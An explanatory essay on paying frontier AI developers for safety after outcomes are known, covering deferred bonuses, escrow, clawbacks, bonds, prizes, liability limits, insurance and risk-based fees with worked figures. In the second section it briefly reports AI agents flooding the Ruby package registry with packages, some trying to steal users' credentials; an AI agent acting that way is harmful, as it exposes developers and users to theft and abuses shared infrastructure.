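# Paying for AI safety after the outcome is known: deferred rewards, clawbacks, bonds and prizes

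## What does it mean to pay for AI safety only after the outcome is known?

Outcome-based payment for AI safety means that an AI developer gains or loses money according to what happens after it has built a system, regardless of what it promised or spent beforehand. Examples include bonuses that vest after years without an accident, recoverable subsidies, forfeitable bonds, and prizes for safety work whose value has become clear. Mining and oil regulators, banks and public grant-makers already use such instruments, while detailed proposals to apply them to AI date mostly from 2024 onwards. These proposals concern the safety effort of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety effort here means costly work that lowers the chance of serious harm and that outsiders can only partly observe.

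### What a regulator can see

Regulators have some information about developers' safety work. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counts three US states that have enacted statutes on frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they assess and contain severe risks. A federal bill of July 2026, the U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to provide transparency reports and incident reports. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual independent audit.

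However, incident reports don't cover every incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, describes a case from May 2026 in which OpenAI's agents flooded the public registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report it to the EU's AI regulator. California's statute, SB 53, has four categories of reportable incident, and LawAI points out elsewhere that three of them apply only after physical harm has occurred.

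Even a complete set of frameworks, audits and incident reports would show results more than effort. Outsiders cannot tell how hard staff tried to break a model before recording that it passed. Public promises are also a poor guide to effort. According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had then secured to a safety team, but the team ended up with 1% to 2%.

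ARI (2025) proposed an advance subsidy, a 25% tax credit for AI security research. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings (with allowances for security) and maintain a public policy on responsible scaling. These conditions all concern inputs and paperwork, so a developer could meet them with research that did little for safety and still receive the credit.

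Arbel favours subsidies but concedes that the most serious objection to them is that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, partly because scores on many safety benchmarks track general capability. Arbel replies that labs already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would make no economic sense. That may answer the worry about outright diversion, but a firm could still relabel work it would have done anyway as safety research, or do the new work half-heartedly.

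### Moral hazard and limited liability

Economists call this problem moral hazard, meaning that a party cuts back on effort that others want but cannot observe. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), written for the award to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, traces it to a conflict of interest combined with actions that nobody can perfectly observe. In the standard example, motor insurance, some drivers would take less care if the insurer paid for every dent, and the insurer could not tell which ones. The policy therefore makes the driver pay part of the bill.

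Developers and the public share an interest in safety, up to a point. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, and finds that the supplier may underinvest in safety because it cannot recover the full benefit through the fees it negotiates. The model covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. The gap between the developer's interest and the public's is presumably wider for catastrophes, since most of the victims would never have been customers.

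Courts can close some of the gap by making a firm pay for the harm it causes, but limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a company worth $5 billion might cause $50 billion of damage, a precaution that would reduce the damage to $5 billion saves its owners nothing, because they lose the whole company either way. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay the damages it may cause, and so liability deters it too little.

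Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, in *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, start from the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas refinery, after which a review panel concluded that BP's leadership on process safety had been ineffective. In their model, nobody else can observe an agent's effort to prevent large, infrequent losses, and the agent can't be made to pay more than it owns. Under the optimal contract, the agent starts on probation and is paid only after enough time has passed without a loss. A loss stops the pay and restarts the probation, and further losses can force the agent to run a smaller business.

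Outcomes are a noisy guide to effort because careful firms sometimes have accidents and careless ones sometimes get lucky. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, shows how to base pay on outcomes anyway. The best contract in the basic model works like a statistical inference. It compares how likely each possible result is under high effort and under low effort, then pays more for results that are more likely under high effort and less for those that are more likely under low effort. Any additional signal that carries information about effort is worth including, even a noisy one. When valuable information arrives late, pay should depend on it, and the instruments below are different ways of arranging that.

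### The instruments

The trigger is the event or measurement that causes the money to be released, forfeited or recovered under the contract or law. The stake is how much wealthier a developer is if the outcome counts as safe than if it counts as harmful. An unconditional subsidy paid in advance has a stake of zero.

A deferred bonus is a reward that the payer promises now and pays after a waiting period if no specified incident has occurred. It is a type of contingent reward because it depends on an outcome. Banks use deferred bonuses for executives, and a regulator could offer one to a whole company. With an escrowed subsidy, a neutral party holds the money and later either pays it to the developer or returns it to the regulator, depending on whether a specified condition is met.

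With a clawback, the developer is paid first, and the regulator has a right to recover the money if later events show that the developer did not earn it. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, combining a tax credit for safety research with rules for recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers and spending the proceeds on public safety initiatives.

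A performance bond is money or a guarantee that the developer posts in advance and forfeits if a stated harm or breach occurs. The developer can post cash, or it can pay a fee to a surety, a third party that guarantees the bond. The US government's purchasing rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), defines the terms for contractors in *28.001 Definitions* (2026): the contractor is the "principal", the protected party is the "obligee", and the most the surety can owe is the "penal sum". A surety's guarantee protects the regulator much as insurance would, but the developer still bears the loss because it owes the surety whatever the surety pays out.

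A prize rewards work that meets a target the sponsor announced beforehand. In retroactive funding, the funder sets no target and instead pays for finished work in proportion to the value it proved to have. *Retroactive Funding* (Owocki, 2026) credits the idea to Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who argued in 2021 that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, tried it late that year. According to Optimism's *RetroPGF Round 1*, a panel of 24 people divided $1 million among 58 of 76 nominated projects, with a median award of $14,670.

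| Instrument | Who holds the money before the outcome | What decides | Who bears the loss if the developer goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred bonus | The payer | The waiting period ends without a stated incident | The staff, if the developer owes them the bonus; if the state is the payer, it still holds the money |
| Escrowed subsidy | A neutral party | A stated condition, such as a period without a serious incident | Whoever financed the work in the meantime; the subsidy goes back to the regulator if the condition fails |
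| Clawback | The developer | Later events show that the developer did not earn the money | The regulator, as one creditor among many |
| Performance bond in cash | The regulator or a custodian | A stated harm or breach | The developer's owners and creditors; the regulator already has the cash |
| Performance bond with a surety | Nobody need set cash aside; the surety promises a fixed maximum | A stated harm or breach | The surety |
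| Prize | The sponsor | The work meets the announced target | The investors who financed the work |
| Retroactive funding | The funder | Judges assess the value of finished work | The investors who financed the work, often with no promise of payment |

The table shows the usual arrangement, which contract terms or bankruptcy law can change. The last column covers only the money in the contract. If the harm exceeds that sum and the developer cannot pay the rest, the victims bear the remaining loss under all of these instruments.

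### One subsidy of $100 million under four contracts

Suppose a regulator offers a developer $100 million for a safety programme. The thorough version of the programme costs $90 million. A thin version costs $30 million and yields the same reports and test results. The contract defines a serious incident and runs for five years. (All the figures are invented.)

If the regulator pays in advance, the developer keeps the money whatever happens. It is left with $10 million if it runs the thorough programme and $70 million if it runs the thin one, and an incident in the fourth year changes neither figure. A conscientious developer might do the work properly, but the contract gives it no reason to.

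With escrow, a bank holds the $100 million for the five years. It pays the developer if there is no incident and returns the money to the regulator if there is one, so the developer has $100 million at stake however weak its finances become. But the developer must now find $90 million of its own to do the work. A company with large reserves can manage that, but a start-up has to borrow against a payment that may never come, and its lender will charge for the risk.

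A recoverable subsidy solves the cash problem because the developer receives its $100 million on the first day. The clawback nominally puts the full $100 million at stake again, but after a serious incident customers leave and victims sue, and a developer with $15 million left can repay only that much. Its owners can foresee this at the start, so for them the clawback adds at most $15 million to what they stand to lose. It is weakest after the worst incidents, which leave the least money to recover.

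In the bonded version, the regulator pays $100 million at the start and the developer posts a performance bond for the same amount. If the developer posts cash, it hands over as much as it received, so the arrangement is effectively escrow. If a surety backs the bond instead, the developer can spend the $100 million and pays the surety a fee of, say, $2 million a year. After an incident, the surety pays the regulator $100 million even if the developer is bankrupt, then tries to recover the money from the developer.

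The surety bond therefore protects the regulator, but it does not by itself strengthen the developer's incentive. If the developer has only $15 million left, the surety can reclaim only $15 million, just as the regulator could under the clawback. A competent surety will anticipate this and demand collateral, inspect the developer's work or refuse the business. The bond thus shifts the problem of unobservable effort to a party with its own money at risk, which may or may not solve it better than a government office would.

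Whether a secure stake of $100 million is enough to motivate the thorough programme depends on how much the extra $60 million of work lowers the chance of an incident.

### A bonus for safety or a forfeit for harm

A regulator could offer a developer a bonus of $100 million after five years without a serious incident, or make it forfeit $100 million if one occurs in that time. Either way, an incident leaves the developer $100 million poorer than it would otherwise be. A developer that cares only about expected money, and can afford the forfeit, would put the same effort into safety under both.

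Holmström's framework makes the reason visible. Let *s* be the payment, which varies with the outcome, and *c* the cost of effort. The developer prefers high effort if

E[*s* | high] − *c*(high) ≥ E[*s* | low] − *c*(low),

where E[*s* | high] is the payment it can expect on average after high effort. Turning the bonus into the forfeit subtracts $100 million from the payment in every outcome: $100 million becomes zero after a clean record, and zero becomes a loss of $100 million after an incident. The subtraction appears on both sides and cancels. It does not cancel in the condition for signing the contract at all,

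E[*s* | high] − *c*(high) ≥ *U*,

where *U* is what the developer could earn by declining.

The two offers therefore differ in who pays and who can take part. The bonus costs taxpayers $100 million after every clean period, including those in which the developer was just lucky. Part of that money is usually rent, which is what a developer receives beyond the cost of its effort because nobody can observe that effort. The forfeit costs taxpayers nothing, but it shuts out any developer without $100 million to lose and gives the others a reason to leave. Tsoy finds a comparable effect for mandatory minimum safety levels. In the model, they raise safety investment, but strict levels cut profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

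Whether exclusion is a drawback depends on which firms it excludes. A regulator may well prefer that a firm with nothing to lose not train the most capable models, though the same rule protects large incumbents from competition. A scheme can also combine a forfeit with a reward. A developer that posts $40 million and can earn $60 million faces the same $100 million gap between a bad outcome and a good one. In the model of Biais and colleagues, the agent starts with no cash and so has nothing to forfeit at first, which means the incentive has to come from future pay that the agent can still lose.

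### Rare, late and ruinous harm

An ordinary performance bond secures work that the buyer can inspect at handover. A developer's bond against catastrophe would secure the absence of an event, which is much harder to check.

Catastrophes are rare, so a good outcome is weak evidence of thorough work. Suppose thorough work cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. A year without a catastrophe then has a probability of 99% after thorough work and 98% after thin work, so the regulator learns almost nothing from it. Smaller, more frequent events would be more informative if somebody reported them, but a developer has a reason not to when $100 million depends on a clean record.

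Harm may also appear years after the work. Holmström thinks longer vesting periods are unlikely to distort executives' behaviour and that current ones may still be too short. However, Biais and colleagues assume the agent (here, the developer) is more impatient than the principal (the regulator). If so, a payment due in ten years costs the regulator more, in today's money, than it is worth to the developer. Owocki also lists the timing of cash flow among the unsolved problems of retroactive funding.

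A catastrophe may also cost more than a developer can pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage on the commercial market. Based on finances in mid-2025, Trout judges that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a liability of that size, that start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and that Anthropic and OpenAI might have survived by raising more capital. That assessment is out of date because the largest start-ups have grown a great deal since, but a catastrophe could also cost far more than $20 billion. Commercial insurance against human extinction is impossible, as Trout notes, and no regulator could collect a bond after it either. Financial incentives could still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly, to the extent that the precautions developers take against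 smaller catastrophes also guard against the largest ones.

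## How large must the stake be when harm is rare and could bankrupt the firm?

A firm with $100 million at stake can justify spending another $60 million on safety only if that work lowers the chance of an incident by at least 60 percentage points. No precaution can do that when the chance starts at 1% or 2%, so the stake must be much larger for a rare catastrophe.

Let *c* be the yearly cost of effort, *p*₀ the yearly chance of catastrophe without it, *p*₁ the chance with it, and *S* the stake. Without effort, the developer loses *p*₀*S* on average. With effort, it loses *p*₁*S* and also pays *c*. A developer that cares only about expected money therefore makes the effort if

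*S* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) ≥ *c*.

Suppose safety work costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The stake must be at least $50 million ÷ 0.005 = $10 billion, or 200 times the cost of the work. If the same $50 million halved a risk of 0.1%, the stake would have to be at least $100 billion.

### Three ways to put $10 billion at stake

A regulator could promise the developer a bonus of $10 billion for every year without a catastrophe. A careful developer would collect it 99.5% of the time, so the regulator would pay $9.95 billion a year on average. Of that, $50 million covers the effort and the other $9.9 billion is rent. The rent is this large because a careless developer would also collect the bonus in 99 years out of 100, and the regulator cannot tell the two apart. With five developers in the scheme, taxpayers would pay almost $50 billion a year. The money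 might also attract companies that would otherwise never train a frontier model.

With a bond, the developer posts $10 billion and forfeits it if a catastrophe occurs. A careful developer expects to forfeit an average of $50 million a year (0.5% of $10 billion), on top of the $50 million it spends on safety work. Tying up the money probably costs more than either. If the deposit earns three percentage points less than the developer's investors expect on their capital, the shortfall is $300 million a year. The regulator pays nothing, but a developer without $10 billion needs a surety to guarantee the bond.

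The third option is a fine of $10 billion after the event. Suppose the courts can reach only $4 billion of the developer's assets. Effort then saves the developer, on average, 0.5% of $4 billion, or $20 million a year, but costs $50 million, so the developer doesn't make the effort. Raising the fine to $100 billion doesn't change this, because the courts can still take only $4 billion.

### Entry bonds and reversible rewards

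The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler met a similar problem in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), which concerns officials who might take bribes. Suppose an official earns a wage *w*, could earn *v* elsewhere, and can take a bribe *b* with a probability *q* of losing both the bribe and the job. Honesty pays if

*w* − *v* ≥ *b* × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

If the chance of detection is 10%, deterring a $1,000 bribe takes a job that pays $9,000 more than the alternative. That premium is a rent, and applicants would queue for it. Becker and Stigler therefore propose charging recruits an entrance fee. Officials receive the income on the fee as extra salary while they serve, and get the fee itself back as a pension if they retire with a clean record. Officials dismissed for misconduct forfeit the pension, so the fee works as a bond.

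The same device can recover the rent in the bonus scheme. The regulator charges the developer $9.9 billion for the chance to earn $10 billion. A careful developer gets back $9.95 billion on average, which just covers the fee and the $50 million of effort. The fee therefore reduces the rent to zero while leaving the stake at $10 billion.

But a developer with $4 billion can pay an entrance fee of at most $4 billion, which leaves it with $5.9 billion of rent. Under limited liability, each dollar the developer puts up in advance saves the payer a dollar of rent. If the developer has too little, the payer must either hand over the remaining rent or accept a weaker incentive. Whoever keeps forfeited bonds also has a motive to find fault, which is a reason to have a neutral party decide whether a bond is forfeited.

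Omri Ben-Shahar and Anu Bradford's *Reversible Rewards* (2013) describes a way to create a stronger incentive with the same money. An enforcer sets up a fund and offers it to a potential violator as a reward for compliance. If the potential violator refuses the offer and commits the violation, the enforcer may use the fund only to pay for punishing it. The violator therefore loses the reward and also suffers a punishment paid for with the same money. The restriction on the fund matters because an enforcer with a free choice might decide, after the violation, that punishment was no longer worth the expense.

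If each dollar of enforcement costs the violator a dollar, a $5 billion fund creates a stake of $10 billion, because the developer either receives $5 billion or loses $5 billion. That would halve the cost of the bonus scheme, although $5 billion a year is still a great deal to pay for $50 million of work. A developer with only $4 billion can't lose $5 billion, so the reward would have to rise to $6 billion to keep the stake the same. The mechanism also suits visible violations better than catastrophes, because a developer that did everything right would still have a catastrophe in one year out of 200, and the fund would then pay to punish it.

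### Why a firm ignores liability it cannot pay

The fine fails because the developer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models this under strict liability, which makes injurers pay for any harm they cause. In the model, injurers with assets below some threshold take no care, and above it, care increases with assets.

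Shavell separates this from a second distortion, that firms take up dangerous activities too readily. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose no more than $100 million. The developer with $4 billion is in the same position. If it makes no effort, it expects to lose 1% of $4 billion, or $40 million a year. If the catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. The developer would therefore expect to profit from a model that earned it $60 million a year, while everyone else bore most of the risk.

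A negligence rule shrinks the problem because taking due care removes the firm's liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes a payment less likely. In the running example, a careless developer with assets *y* expects to pay 1% of *y* and a careful one expects to pay nothing, so the $50 million effort pays off once assets reach $5 billion. That is half the amount needed under strict liability, but still more than this developer has. The court would also have to establish how careful the developer had been.

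But the prospect of bankruptcy also makes precautions slightly cheaper for the firm, because if an accident does bankrupt it, the money it spent on them would otherwise have gone to its victims. Trout, drawing on Shavell's later work, points out that this hardly matters for rare catastrophes. For the developer with $4 billion, the saving is 0.5% of $50 million, or $250,000 a year.

Shavell considers remedies including minimum asset requirements, compulsory insurance, and a ban on liability insurance. The law could also extend liability to a parent company or another party with assets and some control over the firm. Safety regulation restores care only as far as the regulator knows what to require, and it doesn't stop firms from taking up the activity too readily. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, but prison is costly to society.

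### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two of these remedies. In the model, the state can observe a person's assets but not how careful they are or how much they gain from the activity.

A minimum asset requirement keeps out those with the least to lose, who would also take the least care, and leaves everyone else's incentives unchanged. But it also keeps out some people whose activity is worth more than its expected harm. In the 1986 paper, Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only about $100,000. An operator may be willing and able to pay $100,000 and still fail a requirement to hold $2 million.

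In Shavell's model, the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm. Someone with assets just short of the harm already has nearly the right incentives, so admitting them does almost no damage, while excluding them can prevent a worthwhile activity. Unlike the individuals in the model, companies can raise money. Shavell cites work by Pitchford in which an asset requirement leads owners to put more capital into the firm, which then takes more care.

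Under compulsory insurance, a firm's assets and coverage must together reach the required amount. Whether this improves care depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose the requirement is $10 billion and the developer with $4 billion buys about $6 billion of coverage. A fair premium is roughly $60 million a year for a careless developer and $30 million for a careful one. If the insurer can tell whether the developer is careful, effort saves the developer $30 million in premiums and $20 million in expected losses of its own assets, which together equal the $50 million cost of the effort.

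If the insurer can't tell whether the developer makes the effort, it charges the same premium either way, and the developer doesn't make the effort. Paying the premium also slightly weakens the developer's incentive. After spending $60 million on it, the developer has $3.94 billion left to lose, so effort is worth $19.7 million to it instead of $20 million. Shavell calls this a premium-related moral hazard, to distinguish it from the familiar kind, in which coverage pays a bill the firm would otherwise have paid.

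Even when insurers can't observe care, insurance makes the developer bear more of the cost of being in the business at all. The careless developer now bears about $100 million a year in premiums and expected losses, up from $40 million, and might decide that a marginal project is not worth pursuing. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance is better than a minimum asset requirement if insurers can observe care, and that either may be better if they can't. Trout also reports that the theoretical advice depends on what care affects. Asset requirements may be better where care changes the probability of an accident, and insurance may be better where care changes its size.

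For frontier AI, then, the case for compulsory insurance as an incentive depends on insurers learning things about developers' safety work that regulators don't know.

### Yes-or-no effort and graded effort

So far, the developer has had only two options, and the stake it needs has depended on the cost of effort and the reduction in risk, not on the size of the harm. A stake of $10 billion would be enough to make the developer spend the $50 million whether a catastrophe did $100 billion or $1 trillion of damage. Shavell gives a similar example in which the harm is 100, and care costs 2.49 and lowers the chance of harm from 15% to 10%. A person with assets of only 50 still takes care, because it reduces their expected loss by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, slightly more than it costs.

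Most safety work comes in degrees, though. A developer can always run more tests or hire more researchers. Let *x* be its spending, *p*(*x*) the remaining chance of catastrophe, and *h* the harm. Society is best off when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible, which means spending up to the point where one more dollar reduces the expected harm by exactly one dollar:

−*p*′(*x*) × *h* = 1.

The developer minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*S*, so it stops spending on safety where −*p*′(*x*) × *S* = 1. The two stopping points are the same only if *S* = *h*. If *S* is smaller, the developer stops too early, and if *S* is larger, it spends money on safety that would have done more good elsewhere.

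To see how much this matters, suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and every $50 million of yearly spending halves what remains.

| Stake | Yearly spending the developer chooses | Remaining yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $0 | 1% |
| $10 billion | $24 million | 0.72% |
| $14.4 billion | $50 million | 0.5% |
| $100 billion | $190 million | 0.07% |
| $1 trillion | $356 million | 0.007% |

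With a stake of $10 billion, the developer no longer spends the full $50 million, because it can now stop halfway and the first dollars reduce the risk most. If the harm is $100 billion, the best level of spending is $190 million. At that level, safety work and expected harm together cost society $262 million a year, compared with $745 million when the stake is $10 billion.

A regulator that wants one known precaution can therefore use a stake much smaller than the harm, but if it knows the precaution that precisely, it might do better to require it by law and inspect. Outcome-based payment is most useful when the regulator does not know what the developer should do, and in that case the stake has to be nearly as large as the harm.

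### Do high valuations solve the problem?

The harm could be very large. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) concludes that no single AI firm could cover a catastrophe on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

But AI companies have become very valuable. Trout put OpenAI's valuation at $300 billion in March 2025, and in September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking funding at about $1.4 trillion. If a catastrophe would wipe out that value, the safety effort in the example would be worth 0.5% of it, or $7 billion a year, to shareholders. Even a scandal that took 1% off the share price would cost them $14 billion, more than the required stake. Trout makes a related criticism of the basic judgment-proof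 model, which counts only a firm's current assets and leaves out future profits and anything else the firm would lose in bankruptcy.

This is a good reason to doubt that highly valued developers are indifferent to catastrophe, but it doesn't show that they will take enough care. A stake of $1.4 trillion is less than a tenth of $16 trillion, so it is still too small for graded effort. Shareholders would also escape much of the loss if nobody could trace the catastrophe to their company, or if the government rescued it.

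A high valuation also raises the cost of safety work. Investors pay these prices because they hope the company will win a very large market, and safety work can delay a launch. Suppose the delay adds one percentage point to the chance of losing $1 trillion of that value to a rival. This adds an expected cost of $10 billion to the $50 million in the budget, and the stake needed to justify the work rises to about $2 trillion. Friedman argues that competition gives each firm a reason to cut corners even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Trout suspects that many start-ups see falling behind as the most salient threat to their survival, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion.

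Selling shares may not raise enough to compensate victims, because the share price depends on expected profits, which may collapse in the catastrophe itself. Trout notes that start-ups' assets consist largely of algorithms, brands and skilled staff. Creditors would struggle to sell the algorithms and brands, and the staff can leave.

A developer's own shares make poor collateral for a bond. If a developer pledges $10 billion in shares and a catastrophe makes them worthless, the regulator collects nothing. The pledge also adds no incentive to prevent the catastrophe, because the owners would have lost that value anyway. The bond has to be backed by something that keeps its value when the developer fails, such as government debt or a guarantee from a surety in an unrelated business.

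Friedman proposes that if a developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the other frontier developers would cover the excess, each in proportion to a measure of its own riskiness. Suppose the developer with $4 billion faced a $10 billion liability, and four rivals shared the remaining $6 billion equally. Halving that developer's risk would save each rival $7.5 million a year, or $30 million in total. Together with the developer's own saving of $20 million, this covers the cost of the effort, so the five companies could strike a deal if the rivals could check that the work was done. Friedman expects rivals to do this kind of monitoring and thinks they are well placed to do it. However, a catastrophe that ruined one AI company might also depress the value of the others just when they had to pay.

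### When nobody is left to pay

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, describes extinction as an extreme judgment-proof problem and points out that governments are judgment-proof against it too.

A bonus and a forfeit are also no longer equivalent when the harm is extinction. A developer that has posted a $10 billion bond would lose the money in an extinction, but it would also lose the money if it had kept it, so the bond adds nothing to the stake. A bonus does add to the stake in theory, because developers collect it only in years when people survive. If effort raises the yearly chance of survival from 99% to 99.5%, a $10 billion bonus is worth $50 million more with effort than without. But the developer's owners and staff already stand to lose their lives and everything they own, and if that doesn't make them careful, another $10 billion is unlikely to.

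Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that developers should pay in advance for the risk of extinction (So8res, 2023, *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*). In Soares's view, a company that risks other people's lives and property without being able to cover the damage is in effect stealing from them. Liability insurance can fix this for ordinary accidents, because the insurer pays the victims afterwards. Extinction would leave no one to pay, so the developer would have to pay everyone it puts at risk beforehand, in exchange for permission to take the risk. The price would depend on how recklessly the developer behaved, and Soares thinks a correct price would make reckless development unaffordable.

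Soares does not offer this as a workable policy and doubts that the world could administer it, favouring instead an international halt to AI development, enforced by governments. The post leaves open how to assess the risk, whether future generations have a claim, and whether developers may pay with a share of the wealth they hope AI will create.

Several commenters on the post objected to the price. One pointed out that there is no agreed probability to base it on. Another took forecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, valued the world at 20 times its yearly output, and spread the payments over 77 years, which gave about $100 billion a year for the whole industry. The same commenter found the method suspect because it would charge $1 million a year to anyone whose work had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world, and might prohibit a project with a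 0.38% chance of extinction and a 99% chance of a near-perfect future.

Other objections concerned consent. One commenter would accept a 16% risk of death for $1 million, but would refuse the same risk at any price if they already had $50 million. If the developer needs everyone's agreement, one refusal is enough to stop it. A government could set the price instead, but then people would no longer choose whether to accept the risk, and the payment would be more like a tax than a trade. One commenter worried that lawmakers with the power to charge for expected harm would use it against activities they disliked, and another worried that developers would move to countries without the charge.

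Another objection was that a developer might compensate people only with promises of future wealth. If it had planned to keep 10% of the wealth from superintelligence, it could offer to keep 9% instead and call the difference compensation, without changing anything it does today. Soares had raised the question of paying from future value in the post. In the comments, Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified and stressed the narrower claim that risking other people's property without the means to cover the loss is an indirect form of theft.

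I think the consent objection defeats the scheme as a literal trade but not as a tax on risk, which is roughly what Trout proposes.

Developers of models above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each training run, based on its estimated risk. The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Respondents would estimate the risk and predict what others will answer, and they would earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. A respondent who expects most others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too. Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests that independent experts should make up the great majority of respondents and that the government could ignore a developer's own answer when it sets that developer's fee. The revenue would help fund safety research.

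Charging a fee in advance avoids the problem of collecting after a catastrophe, and it doesn't require a $10 billion deposit. If the government valued the harm at $10 billion, cutting the estimated annual risk from 1% to 0.5% would lower the fee by $50 million a year, enough to pay for the effort. But the fee depends on the experts' estimate of the risk, because the outcome isn't known yet. A developer would therefore save money on the fee only if it convinced the experts that its work was thorough, and it would save the same amount whether or not they were right.

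## How long should the money be held, and what does a clean record prove?

A bonus for one clean year is expensive because a careless developer almost always has a clean year too. A careless developer is less likely to keep a clean record over a longer period, so waiting makes effort matter more to whether the developer collects. But the developer values a bonus less the later it arrives, so the regulator has to promise a larger one.

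### The cheapest payout date

Take a developer that spends $50 million once, at the start, and thereby lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% for as long as anyone watches. It discounts the future at 10% a year, meaning that $1.10 next year is worth $1 to it today. It gets through T years without a catastrophe with probability 0.995^T if it makes the effort and 0.99^T if it doesn't. A bonus B, payable after T clean years, therefore justifies the effort if

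B × (0.995^T − 0.99^T) / 1.1^T ≥ $50 million.

After one year, the two probabilities differ by only half a percentage point, and the bonus has to be $11 billion. After ten years, the gap is 4.7 points, more than nine times as large, while discounting multiplies the required sum by only 2.6, so the bonus falls to $2.8 billion. Over the next ten years, the gap less than doubles, to 8.7 points, but discounting multiplies the sum by 2.6 again, so the bonus rises to $3.9 billion.

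The regulator cares more about the bonus's expected cost than its headline sum. The last three columns of the table show this cost in today's money for regulators with different discount rates, allowing for the chance that a catastrophe cancels the bonus. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Clean years required | Bonus promised | Value to the developer today | Cost to a regulator that discounts at 0% | At 3% | At 5% |
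|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, work out the best payout date for problems of this kind, in which an agent acts once, unobserved, and the consequences emerge over years. In a 2019 version of the paper, they measure how informative a clean record of length T is by

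I(T) = 1 − (chance of a clean record without effort) / (chance of a clean record with effort).

The contract's value to the agent must be at least the cost of effort divided by I(T). In the example, I(T) is 0.5% after one year and 4.9% after ten, so the developer's package shrinks from about $10 billion to about $1 billion. The payer should wait to pay until the yearly percentage growth of I(T) has slowed to the agent's discount rate minus the payer's.

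If the developer discounts at 10% a year, this rule gives a holding period of about 10 years for a regulator that doesn't discount, 15 years for one that discounts at 3%, and 20 years for one that discounts at 5%. A more patient regulator should therefore pay sooner. Each year of delay adds 10% to the bonus to compensate the developer for waiting, and paying later offsets about half of that increase for a regulator that discounts at 5% but none of it for one that doesn't discount.

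The cheapest date to pay is also earlier when the developer is impatient. A start-up that discounts future money at 25% a year would need $6.2 billion if paid after four years, which is roughly the cheapest date, or $10 billion if paid after ten.

The payout date also depends on what the developer gives up by joining. If it would forgo about $2 billion of profit, the regulator has to offer a package worth that much anyway, and $3.3 billion after five clean years is enough to attract the developer and motivate it. Waiting longer would only add to the cost. Hoffmann and colleagues show that two payout dates can be better than one if information arrives in bursts. The early payment mainly attracts the agent, and the late one motivates it. They also find that better monitoring shortens the wait because it reduces the agent's gain from shirking.

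The ten-year figure applies only if the work keeps lowering the risk for ten years. Work on one AI model may stop mattering when the developer retires that model. If that happens after two years, later clean years provide no evidence about the work, and the regulator should pay $6.1 billion at the end of the second year. The regulator must also be able to commit to paying the bonus, because a developer that expects a future government to cancel it will discount it by far more than 10%.

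### What ten clean years prove

Before seeing any record, a regulator might think a developer equally likely to be careful, with a yearly risk of 0.5%, or careless, with a yearly risk of 1%. Each clean year multiplies the odds that the developer is careful by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005. Ten clean years raise the probability that it is careful from 50% to about 51%, and a hundred raise it to 62%. The regulator would need about 584 clean years to be 95% confident that the developer is careful.

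Even a catastrophe wouldn't prove that the developer was careless. A catastrophe is twice as likely with a careless developer as with a careful one, so a catastrophe in the first year would lower the probability that the developer is careful from one in two to one in three.

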